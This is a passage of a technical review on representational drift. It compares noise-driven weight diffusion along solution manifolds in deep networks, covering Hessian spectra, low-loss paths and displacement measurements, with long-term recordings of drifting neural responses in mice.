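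If inputs can go down to −5, the two branches with a silent neuron have a total length of 10, and an undirected random walk spends 64% of its time on them. If inputs can go down to −50, the share rises to 95%. The walk spends most of its time on these branches because they contain more of the solutions, not because a force pulls the network towards them.

Noisy gradient descent also favors low curvature. In this example, the curvature across the path is 2 where both neurons are active and 1 where one is silent. With weak noise of equal strength in both inputs, the time spent on each part is proportional to its length divided by the square root of the curvature. This raises the two shares to 71% and 96%. The number of solutions matters more than the curvature here, though this could differ in other networks.

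Natrajan and Fitzgerald contrast their explanation with that of Ratzon and colleagues, in which noisy learning favours robust solutions. The simulations by Ratzon and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the two explanations. Synaptic noise keeps changing the weights of silent units, so the number of solutions should matter in those networks too. Both explanations are also consistent with a final fraction of active units that does not depend on the noise strength.

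The weaker effect of label noise does not settle the question either. Label noise acts only through the gradient, which is zero for a silent unit, so it never moves the network along that unit's flat directions. A more direct comparison would start copies of the network from the same learned solutions, then run noisy gradient descent in some and undirected diffusion within the solution space in others.

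### What the modeller chooses

Simulations can show that a mechanism is sufficient to cause drift, but the modeller chooses the noise. Aitken and colleagues searched for the noise strengths that best fitted their mouse data, so the good fit of dropout does not show that the cortex has dropout-like noise. Drift may not even require changes in the synapses. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* models a recurrent network in which fluctuations in how easily neurons fire change the activity while the synapses stay fixed. In this model, a neuron's preferred stimulus stays near an anchor point, whereas a random walk driven by synaptic noise could eventually reverse the preference completely.

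The learning rate is another choice, and it has a large effect on the speed of drift. Under the η³ law, a network with a learning rate of 0.2, as in the ring simulation, drifts 8,000 times as fast as it would at 0.01. Nobody knows how many simulated updates correspond to a day in an animal's life. Simulations can therefore predict which stimuli drift faster, or what happens when irrelevant noise increases, much more reliably than how many days drift takes.

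Limits on the weights can affect the outcome of purely random drift just as much. Natrajan and Fitzgerald had to cap the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector, because undirected diffusion would otherwise increase it forever. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the weight vectors grew until their lengths were close to the cap. A larger cap produced fewer engaged neurons and greater robustness. With a small cap and negative biases, most neurons were silent and few were saturated, which is more realistic.

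Most of these simulations also keep the task fixed, whereas animals keep learning new things. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of tasks without adding synaptic noise. After each task, they measured the networks' responses to the same test inputs from the first task. In an image classifier, mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the training preserved performance on those tasks, but the responses changed more with every new task. A method that penalised changes to important weights kept the responses nearly constant, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

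A recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks one after another behaved similarly when it rehearsed stored examples. Its accuracy on old tasks was almost always at least 95%, but the correlation between its early and late activity on the first task fell to 0.59.

Si and Qin also added a penalty that kept the image classifier's responses to the first task close to their original values. This reduced drift without lowering accuracy on the first task, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. In these simulations, each task adds requirements that change the set of good solutions, so the weights have to move even without diffusion. Si and Qin caution that the amount of drift could reflect the constraint that protects old knowledge, the distance the weights travel, random fluctuations or a combination of these.

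## Measurements in trained deep networks

In a deep network, unlike in an animal, researchers can record every weight after every update and compute how sharply the loss curves in any direction. These measurements show that large networks have very many nearly flat directions, and that their weights keep changing after performance has leveled off. It is harder to tell whether the weights diffuse freely along a solution manifold, because motion under many weak restoring forces can look like free diffusion.

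### Estimating a Hessian spectrum

The Hessian of a model with 168 million parameters has 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But one can compute the product Hv for any vector v without writing down H, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation gives this product for the cost of a few gradient calculations. Another method compares the gradients at two nearby points:

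Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tried several values on a language model with 160 million parameters. Isolated large eigenvalues appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

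The Lanczos method turns such products into an estimate of the spectrum. It multiplies a random direction by H, removes the part along earlier directions, rescales the rest to length 1, and repeats with the new direction. After m steps, it has reduced H to an m × m matrix. Each eigenvalue of this small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H, and its weight estimates the group's size.

The method finds the largest eigenvalues first and resolves those near zero poorly. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Rounding errors also gradually make the directions less perpendicular to each other, which creates spurious copies of eigenvalues, known as ghost eigenvalues. This limited *HessFormer* (2025), which measured a language model with 70 billion parameters, to ten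 steps.

Granziol and Juarev also used ten steps, on an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1% of the largest, and all smaller ones merge into one peak around zero. If the eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this peak would contain all but the first hundred, even though none of them would be zero.

### What the spectra look like

Sagun and colleagues computed the complete Hessian spectra of small networks in 2016 and 2017, and Ghorbani and colleagues used the Lanczos method to estimate the spectra of larger image classifiers in 2019. In these and similar studies, most eigenvalues lay in a bulk near zero, with a few large outliers. Image classifiers had roughly as many outliers as classes.

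Meterez and colleagues measured eigenvalues much deeper in the bulk, using a language model with 168 million parameters that they had trained on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and kept all the directions in memory, which took about 750 gigabytes, so that they could make the directions orthogonal again at every step. This let them resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest.

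With small and medium batches, the spectrum had about as many large eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary had entries (8,192), and these belonged mostly to the output layer. In the long tail that followed, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(-0.65) for the Hessian and i^(-0.96) for the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. The shape of the tail did not depend on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling of the parameters. The tail eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's number of parameters.

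A solution manifold with the Morse–Bott property would have a gap between zero and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue in the normal directions. The tail of the measured spectrum shows no visible gap and keeps falling until the eigenvalues are too small to resolve.

The model should nevertheless have some exact zero modes. It has 192 attention heads of dimension 64. If they use rotary position encoding, each head has 4,160 flat dimensions, for a total of about 800,000, or half a percent of all dimensions. Surplus parameters cannot add more, because 3 billion tokens give far more equations than the model has parameters. Meterez and colleagues compared the tails up to about the 10-millionth eigenvalue, so the zero modes from symmetry would lie beyond that range. Most of the nearly flat directions they measured have some curvature.

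The Gauss–Newton matrix is a better place than the Hessian to look for zero modes from symmetry. A parameter change that leaves every output the same is always a zero mode of the Gauss–Newton matrix, but the theorem guarantees a zero mode of the Hessian only where the gradient is zero. Trained language models are often not at a minimum. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-parameter model and concluded that it had not memorised the test text. In the smaller model, after Adam's rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones for batches of 64 sequences, and much larger for batches of 1,024. They came almost entirely from one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is nearly inactive units, whose tiny gradients make Adam's divisor very small.

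### When a small eigenvalue counts as zero

Meterez and colleagues found that language-model training usually operates at the edge of stability, where a slightly larger learning rate or a smaller batch would make training diverge on a local quadratic approximation of the loss. For plain full-batch gradient descent, this edge is at ηλ = 2, where η is the learning rate and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At that learning rate, a direction with an eigenvalue a million times smaller has a relaxation time of half a million updates. Their run with 1,024 sequences per batch had fewer than 3,000 updates, so such a direction would be effectively flat during the run.

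At the edge of stability, the formulas for bounded fluctuation fail in the steepest directions but may still hold in the many flatter ones.

The theory's assumption of nearly constant curvature has better support. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation at various points in training and continued training on it. Approximations made early in training failed almost immediately, but those made 80% of the way through or later predicted the change in loss to within 10% for at least another 5% of the run. Because this test compared losses, which hardly change along flat directions, it gives little information about how the weights moved along those directions.

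### Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Hessian spectra describe the loss only near one point, so they can't show whether distant solutions belong to one connected set. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. investigated this by training networks from different random starting weights and searching for paths between them. The loss usually rises along the straight line between two such networks, but both groups found curved paths along which it stays low.

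Draxler and colleagues used an algorithm called AutoNEB, which places a chain of points, called pivots, on the straight line between two trained networks. It then moves each pivot at right angles to the chain to lower the loss there, and adds pivots wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high.

Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to symmetries. This cannot be the whole explanation. A symmetry leaves the network's output the same for every input, but separately trained networks usually make different mistakes on new data, so a path between them must pass through networks that compute different functions. Surplus parameters are the more likely source. The classifier in the next experiment has about 2.7 million parameters, and 50,000 training images with ten outputs each impose at most 500,000 equations. (Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies adds further equations,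 so even here the count does not guarantee an exactly flat direction.)

Huang and Deng also cite a theorem by Nguyen that, for sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, the parameter settings with loss at or below any given level form a connected, unbounded set. Such a set need not be a smooth manifold. For example, the solutions of x²y² = 0 form a cross, which is connected and unbounded but is not a manifold at the point where its lines meet.

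The paths therefore support the idea of large connected sets of good solutions, but low loss along a path does not imply that the loss is equal and minimal everywhere on it. A low-loss path could slope gently or cross shallow barriers, so its tangent need not be a zero mode. Even an exactly flat path would not show that noise moves a network along it.

### Curvature along the paths

Di Carlo and colleagues tested how noise affects training on such paths. They trained several copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and connected pairs of them with AutoNEB. The loss fell between the first and second pivots and then stayed roughly constant, but the curvature kept rising towards the interior of the path. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both increased, and the whole spectrum, estimated from 1,024 training examples, shifted upward.

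A rise in curvature away from the ends of a path should push a network back towards them, when averaged over fluctuations. To measure this push, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks at points along a path, ran 15 ordinary SGD updates, moved the weights to the nearest point on the path, and repeated this many times. Moving the weights back after every update would have removed the effect, because fluctuations off the path take time to build up.

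The networks returned to the nearer end, and those that started deeper inside took longer. They returned even though the loss was slightly higher at the end, so the force from the noise was stronger than the slope of the loss. They returned faster with smaller batches. They also returned faster with larger learning rates, even when Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. This is good evidence for a force that comes from noise, because the loss along the path was the same in every run.

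In the simplest theory, the force is inversely proportional to batch size, so the return time should grow in proportion to batch size, but the measured time grew roughly exponentially. The opposing slope of the loss could explain part of the difference, because it makes the net force shrink faster than the force from the noise as batch size increases. Adam and SGD with momentum showed a stronger effect than plain SGD. This is expected for momentum, which makes each gradient move the weights further in total.

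In the straight valley with one normal direction, a fourfold rise in curvature only halved the long-run probability of finding a particle there. The effect can be much larger in a network, because the contributions of all normal directions multiply. If noise is equally strong in every direction, a 1% rise in curvature along each of 1,000 normal directions reduces the probability by a factor of about 145. Curvature alone could therefore plausibly keep a network away from the middle of a path, as Di Carlo and colleagues argue.

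The experiment does not show that an unconstrained network would return to the same end of the path. Without the projection, SGD left the path and moved in other directions. The path is a single curve in a space of millions of dimensions, and the network may diffuse or move systematically along many other flat directions. AutoNEB may also select unusual paths, as Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge.

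They therefore repeated the curvature measurements along straight lines between trained networks. Two copies of a network shared the first k epochs of training and then saw the data in different orders. As k increased, the loss barrier between the final networks quickly disappeared, but a bump in curvature persisted to larger values of k. This happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

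Normalisation layers may account for some of the rise in curvature. Where they make the output independent of a weight vector's length, halving that length quadruples the curvature. The midpoint between two weight vectors of equal length at right angles is shorter than either by a factor of √2, so the curvature there would double even if the network computed the same function. AutoNEB starts from the straight line between the endpoints, and its final path may keep some of this shortening. The resulting force would still be real, since SGD responds to the actual Hessian, as Di Carlo and colleagues point out. But part of it would push the weights towards greater length rather than towards a particular function.

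### How far trained networks move

Early measurements of displacement seemed to conflict. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts a 2017 result by Hu and colleagues, who found normal diffusion, with one by Hoffer and colleagues, who found that the weights' displacement grew only logarithmically with time. Hoffer and colleagues measured displacement from the untrained starting weights, however, so their result describes the beginning of training. Later studies measured the movement of networks that had already learned their task:

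| Study | Networks and conditions | Late growth of squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Dynamics* | Several networks on MNIST and CIFAR; constant learning rate, no weight decay | About proportional to time, after rescaling by the gradient noise |
| *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* | ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10; plain SGD, learning rate 0.1, batches of 1,024 | Exponent 0.78 |
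| Kunin and colleagues | Five pretrained ImageNet classifiers; momentum 0.9, weight decay, batches of 256 | A power law whose exponent depends on the settings and the length of the run |

*Comparing Dynamics* comes closest to reporting ordinary diffusion. Once the training loss was near zero, the displacement curves from different starting times coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, and for moderate times they rose in proportion to time. None levelled off partway, as they would if the weights were temporarily trapped. When one network in the study was cut from 10,000 hidden units to ten, the loss no longer reached zero and the curves did suggest trapping. The agreement with ordinary diffusion was weaker in the largest networks. ResNet-18 was not trained long enough to reach the late stage fully, and for deeper networks the curves had the right slope but coincided less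 well.

The networks in *Comparing Dynamics* may not have had a solution manifold in the strict sense, because most were trained with a loss that never reaches zero at finite weights. Without weight decay, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower this loss by scaling up its weights, so part of the movement late in training was probably directed toward lower loss.

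The exponent of 0.78 for ResNet-14 appeared after about 21,000 updates, and the movement was still subdiffusive in a run ten times as long as the main one. The exponent was measured over windows of 1,000 updates, or about 20 passes through the data. Shuffling could have lowered it, because gradient noise along flat directions largely cancels over each pass. With a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 near the start of training, the value for steady motion in one direction.

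Kunin and colleagues resumed training their networks for ten epochs, or about 50,000 updates. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the distance from the starting point kept growing. In ResNet-18, a higher learning rate lowered the exponent of the power law fitted to this growth, because movement in steep directions then tends to reverse from one step to the next. The exponent also rose with the length of the run, so it is not a fixed property of the network.

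These runs were far too short for many directions to settle. With ResNet-18's learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and momentum of 0.9, the relaxation time is about 1,000/λ updates, so directions with eigenvalues λ below 0.02 would not have settled in ten epochs. Directions constrained only by weight decay, which provides a curvature of 10⁻⁴, would need about ten million updates, or 2,000 epochs.

### Springs that look like diffusion

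Kunin and colleagues explain the growing displacement without diffusion along a manifold. They assume that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, so an exact zero mode receives no noise. All the movement then comes from directions with positive curvature and continues until they have all settled. Measurements on ResNet-18 support this assumption. The network spread about equally far along the first and thirtieth eigenvectors, though the curvature was six times as large along the first.

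A spectrum like the one in the language model makes this explanation more convincing. Suppose 168 million directions have eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the noise variance in each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue. The total squared displacement then grows with an exponent of about 0.92 when the first thousand directions have settled, and 0.82 when the first million have. Although no direction in this calculation is flat, the result would be hard to distinguish from slightly slowed diffusion over any realistic run.

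Measurements of separate directions also suggest that sampling noise is weak along flat ones. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) split the movement of the weights late in training into perpendicular components and compared the variance of each with the flatness of the loss in that direction. Flatter directions had less variance across different batch sizes and learning rates. Flatness here is the width of the interval within which the loss stays below e times its minimum, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The variance falls roughly as the fourth power of this width, so a direction twice as flat has about a sixteenth of the variance.

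In trained networks, the weights vary less in flatter directions, whereas the position of a particle on a spring in a uniform heat bath would vary more. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives this inverse relation for linear networks and interprets it as a higher effective temperature in directions where the valley is narrow. The relation is consistent with the theory that sampling noise has no component along the manifold and causes only slow diffusion there. But the measurements cover a limited stretch of training, and the weights may not have had time to spread along flat directions. The low variance therefore does not show that the weights are confined in those directions.

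In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while giving the weights random kicks that did not depend on the data and could push them along flat directions directly. They found no sign of *caging*, in which a particle rattles around in one place for a long time before escaping. The overlap between the current and earlier weights fell roughly as one over the square root of time. Diffusion around a ring at a single speed would make it fall exponentially, so these networks probably moved at a wide range of speeds.

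### What a test of free diffusion requires

The displacement exponents above describe movement in all directions combined. A clearer test would measure movement along directions that are flat because of a known symmetry and compare it with movement in directions of small but positive curvature. In an attention head, for instance, one can calculate the flat directions of the value and output matrices from the weights, without estimating the Hessian.

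The result would depend on the optimiser. Plain SGD's steps are at right angles to a symmetry's flat directions, but Adam's generally are not, because Adam divides each component of the gradient by a different number. Adam can therefore move the weights directly along these directions, and diffusion could follow the η² law instead of the η³ law. With the usual momentum of 0.9, successive steps are similar, so the test should compare weights much more than ten updates apart.

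When training uses weight decay, the test should use only the rotations, which stay exactly flat. If the network has normalisation layers, the test should measure the length and direction of the weights separately, because noise tends to increase the length.

The learning rate also has to stay constant. Di Carlo and colleagues trained their Wide ResNets with a common schedule that divides the learning rate by five four times, or 625-fold in total. This slows diffusion per update by a factor of about 390,000 under the η² law and about 240 million under the η³ law. Any diffusion in such a network must therefore happen almost entirely before the last reductions, while directed motion may still be under way.

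## Recordings of representational drift in animals

Experimenters record neural activity in an animal for weeks using either implanted electrodes, which detect the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, or calcium imaging, which films neurons containing a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. They present the same odours, images or maze on each recording day. The responses to one stimulus form a vector with one entry per neuron, and the correlation or angle between the vectors from two days shows how much the response has changed.

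*Learning continually with representational drift* defines drift to exclude changes that revert to a mean, such as those caused by attention, excitability or chance events at synapses. Two recordings cannot distinguish drift from such changes, so the review recommends long studies with as many sessions as possible.

### Odours in the mouse piriform cortex

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, a preprint that *Nature* published in 2021, recorded from the piriform cortex, the area that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network crudely models. They cemented an electrode probe to each mouse's skull and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each.

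Responses recorded on the same day agreed closely, with an R² of 0.94. R² fell to 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16, 0.22 after 24 and 0.08 after 32. The correlations, which are the square roots of these values, fell roughly exponentially, by a factor of e about every four weeks. A decoder trained on activity just after the first sniff on the first day identified 74% of odours that day but only 33% on day 32; guessing would have given 25%. The fraction of neurons that responded to an odour hardly changed, so the piriform cortex had not simply become less responsive.

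A probe that slipped from one neuron to another would also produce apparent drift. But a neuron's spike shapes on day 0 and day 32 had a median correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day.

The mice had no task for most odours, so there was no performance to measure. In a separate experiment, Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with foot shocks. The mice kept trying to escape from that odour throughout the recordings, while the neural response to it drifted by 1.2 degrees per day, about as fast as the responses to neutral odours.

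### Does the activity rotate?

In the linear theories, the similarity between a stimulus's old and new patterns decays exponentially to zero, while the similarities between different stimuli stay the same. The piriform recordings agree with the predicted decay. In an exponential fit, the angle between old and new patterns approached 89.4 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected for unrelated patterns.

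Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, found a similar decay in six mice that walked through a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions. The correlation between activity patterns for the same position was 0.47 for adjacent sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. An exponential with a time constant of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days, fitted the decay better than a straight line or a power law, and adding a permanent component did not improve the fit. But the recordings covered less than one and a half time constants, so a small permanent component could have gone undetected.

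Exponential decay is weak evidence for rotation, because it would also occur if a fixed fraction of neurons, chosen at random each day, took on entirely new responses.

The two studies differ on whether the similarities between responses to different stimuli are stable over time. In the maze, the table of similarities between 36 positions had an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions. The best-fitting rotation or reflection raised the correlation between two sessions' activity from 0.33 to 0.98. In the piriform cortex, the similarities between odours gradually changed, and over long intervals they differed almost as much as if the odour labels had been shuffled.

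The maze data show that the map kept its shape, but neither result shows that it changed through many small random rotations. Neighbouring positions in a maze tend to evoke similar activity, so the table could stay nearly the same even if a different set of neurons encoded the map every day. A rotation could also match the old map to the new one in that case, because there are far more neurons than positions.

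The piriform result could come partly from recording only about 60 neurons per mouse. Suppose two stimuli evoke the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) in three neurons, and a rotation turns the second pattern into (0.6, 0, 0.8) while leaving the first unchanged. The cosine between the patterns is 0.6 before and after, but an experimenter who recorded only the first two neurons would measure a rise from 0.6 to 1. In a small sample, such errors are similar on nearby days and become unrelated as the activity drifts, so the measured similarities would change more and more with time, as they did in the piriform cortex, even if the true similarities stayed fixed.

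### Familiar odours, time and experience

The prediction that responses to frequent stimuli drift more slowly has the most direct support. Schoonover and colleagues exposed five mice to one set of odours every day and, from day 16, to a second set every eight days. Responses to the familiar odours drifted by 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 for the unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, daily exposure stopped after 16 days, and responses to both sets then drifted by 1.0 degree per day. This fits the linear network, where the speed of drift depends on how often a stimulus occurs now, not on how often it occurred in the past.

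The linear network explains the size of the effect less well. In this network, a stimulus has to make up half of all examples to drift about half as fast as the background, and at 1% of examples it drifts only about 1% more slowly. The test odours were presumably a small part of what the mice smelled each day, so either these presentations caused far more learning than ordinary sniffing or another mechanism slowed the drift.

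Experience seems to speed up drift in the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) let mice explore two familiar environments at different intervals over several weeks. Time changed how active the neurons were, and experience changed which places they responded to. Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, describe a companion study by Khatib and colleagues, in which the amount of active exploration, but not elapsed time, predicted drift within a day. Lee and Brandon caution that more active animals also vary their behaviour more, which could account for part of the effect.

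In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, responses in the prefrontal cortex of trained mice changed as much over a week without the task as over a week of daily practice.

Such comparisons could help separate the sources of noise, because sampling noise moves the weights only when the animal learns, whereas synaptic noise acts all the time. But a mouse kept away from a task for a week still learns from whatever happens in its cage, so sampling noise still moves its weights during that week.

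### Irrelevant input and the direction of drift

The prediction that more irrelevant input speeds up drift remains untested. Pashakhanloo found no study that specifically examined irrelevant stimuli, and suggested testing it with a task in which animals detect an odour among distracting background odours that the experimenter controls.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) found that mouse responses to simple gratings were highly stable over weeks, while responses to natural movies drifted. Pashakhanloo suggests that complex stimuli contain more information that a network of limited capacity has to discard, which would add noise.

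Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv found the opposite effect in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* (2024). When mice spent an hour in a new environment after each visit to a familiar track, their hippocampal responses to the track drifted less. This is not a direct test either, because the new experience came at a different time and place. Under Oja's rule, ignored inputs disturb a network at a solution only when they occur together with learned ones.

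Nobody seems to have tested whether some pairs of patterns rotate faster than others. Under Oja's rule, such a difference would point to sampling noise rather than synaptic noise. Most measurements give only the total change for each stimulus. In the maze, drift was about equally fast at all positions, and *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that drift in the olfactory cortex depends fairly little on an odour's chemistry. Neither observation shows how the total change is divided among directions. The uneven changes that Aitken and colleagues found in the visual cortex suggest that it is divided unequally, but dropout can also reproduce them, so they do not point specifically to sampling noise.

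Experience can also steer drift. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) measured which orientation of a grating each neuron preferred. Under normal conditions, this preference changed by about 0.3 degrees per day. When mice wore goggles that let them see contours of only one orientation for 28 days, the neurons' preferences moved towards that orientation, but the changes were about as large as before. After 21 days of normal vision, the original distribution of preferences had largely returned.

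The goggles changed the data and so probably moved the solution manifold. The recovery suggests that a restoring force acts on the distribution of preferences, though individual neurons may not have returned to their old preferences. In the model that Bauer and colleagues propose, random synaptic changes shift the preferences and Hebbian learning opposes these shifts, so under normal vision the preferred orientation cannot diffuse entirely freely.

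### Why recordings cannot identify zero modes

A zero mode is a direction in the space of weights, so finding one requires knowing the weights and how the brain updates them on average. Recordings provide neither, and nobody knows what loss, if any, the brain minimises. If activity changes while behaviour stays the same, the weights may have moved along a zero mode. They may instead have moved against a weak restoring force, or in a direction that harms some ability the experiment did not test.

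Behaviour may not depend on the recorded area. Schoonover and colleagues point out that the olfactory bulb, where responses to odours are stable, also sends signals to several other regions. If those regions identify odours, stable behaviour is weak evidence that changes in the piriform cortex are harmless.

The input to the brain can change as well. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, fourteen people looked freely at repeated images in six sessions over two to four weeks. Their gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that a person had looked at less and fed these images to an image-recognition network with fixed weights. The network's activity also differed more between sessions that were further apart, so changes in gaze alone can produce apparent drift. The stronger drift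 for natural movies in mice could have a similar cause, because there is more to look at in a movie than in a grating.

Running and arousal can affect many brain areas at once. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) found apparent drift while animals viewed natural images, even in a part of the hippocampus whose neurons did not respond reliably to those images.

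But behaviour probably does not explain all drift. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to control what mice sensed, and found that differences in sensory input or behaviour did not detectably change the rate of drift. IFLScience reports that only 164 of the 391 place cells (neurons that fire at a particular location) had the same preferred location on day 5 as on day 1. When Peters and colleagues removed the variation associated with position, velocity, acceleration and the force the mice applied to the apparatus, the time constant lengthened only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions. Gaze and attention were not among these variables, so they could still have contributed.

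### Rival biological explanations

Schoonover and colleagues suggest that drift occurs in the piriform cortex because learning about new odours overwrites the traces of old ones. This would explain why responses to an odour change even when the animal does not smell it, and why daily exposure slows the change. The weights would then move because the animal keeps learning new things, as in Si and Qin's simulations, and not because noise pushes them along a fixed manifold.

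Elyasaf and colleagues designed their experiment to test this idea. They expected new experiences to increase drift, but drift decreased, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, at least in the hippocampus. They suggest that different memories occupy separate areas in the space of activity patterns and limit one another's movement.

Another explanation is compensated instability, in which synapses change constantly and learning repairs the damage. *Learning continually with representational drift* argues that synaptic turnover alone would make an animal forget, so some form of plasticity has to maintain performance. This resembles diffusion driven by synaptic noise, because the repair acts as a restoring force toward the manifold but does not correct movement along it. The repair might also happen in a downstream area that keeps relearning how to read the changing activity.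 The two areas together would then still have a flat direction, but each change would cause errors until the downstream area adapted.

A neuron's excitability can change without any change in its synapses. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, preferred stimuli shift only within bounds. Such shifts would not count as drift under the review's definition, although a few weeks of data might not reveal the bounds. In the virtual-reality study, more excitable place cells drifted less, which supports a role for excitability but does not show that the synapses stayed fixed.

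Some recordings suggest that drift has causes beyond independent noise in each area. When one cortical region in the maze study changed more than expected from its exponential curve, the others tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.66. Shared experience could produce this correlation, but independent synaptic noise would not. A poorly aligned imaging session could also make all four regions appear to change together, and the study's controls for behaviour and early learning would not remove that effect.

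In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which provides input to the rest of the hippocampus, while mice explored familiar virtual environments. This markedly reduced drift downstream. They also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily. Diffusion at a constant learning rate would not produce such bursts, but a temporary rise in the learning rate could.
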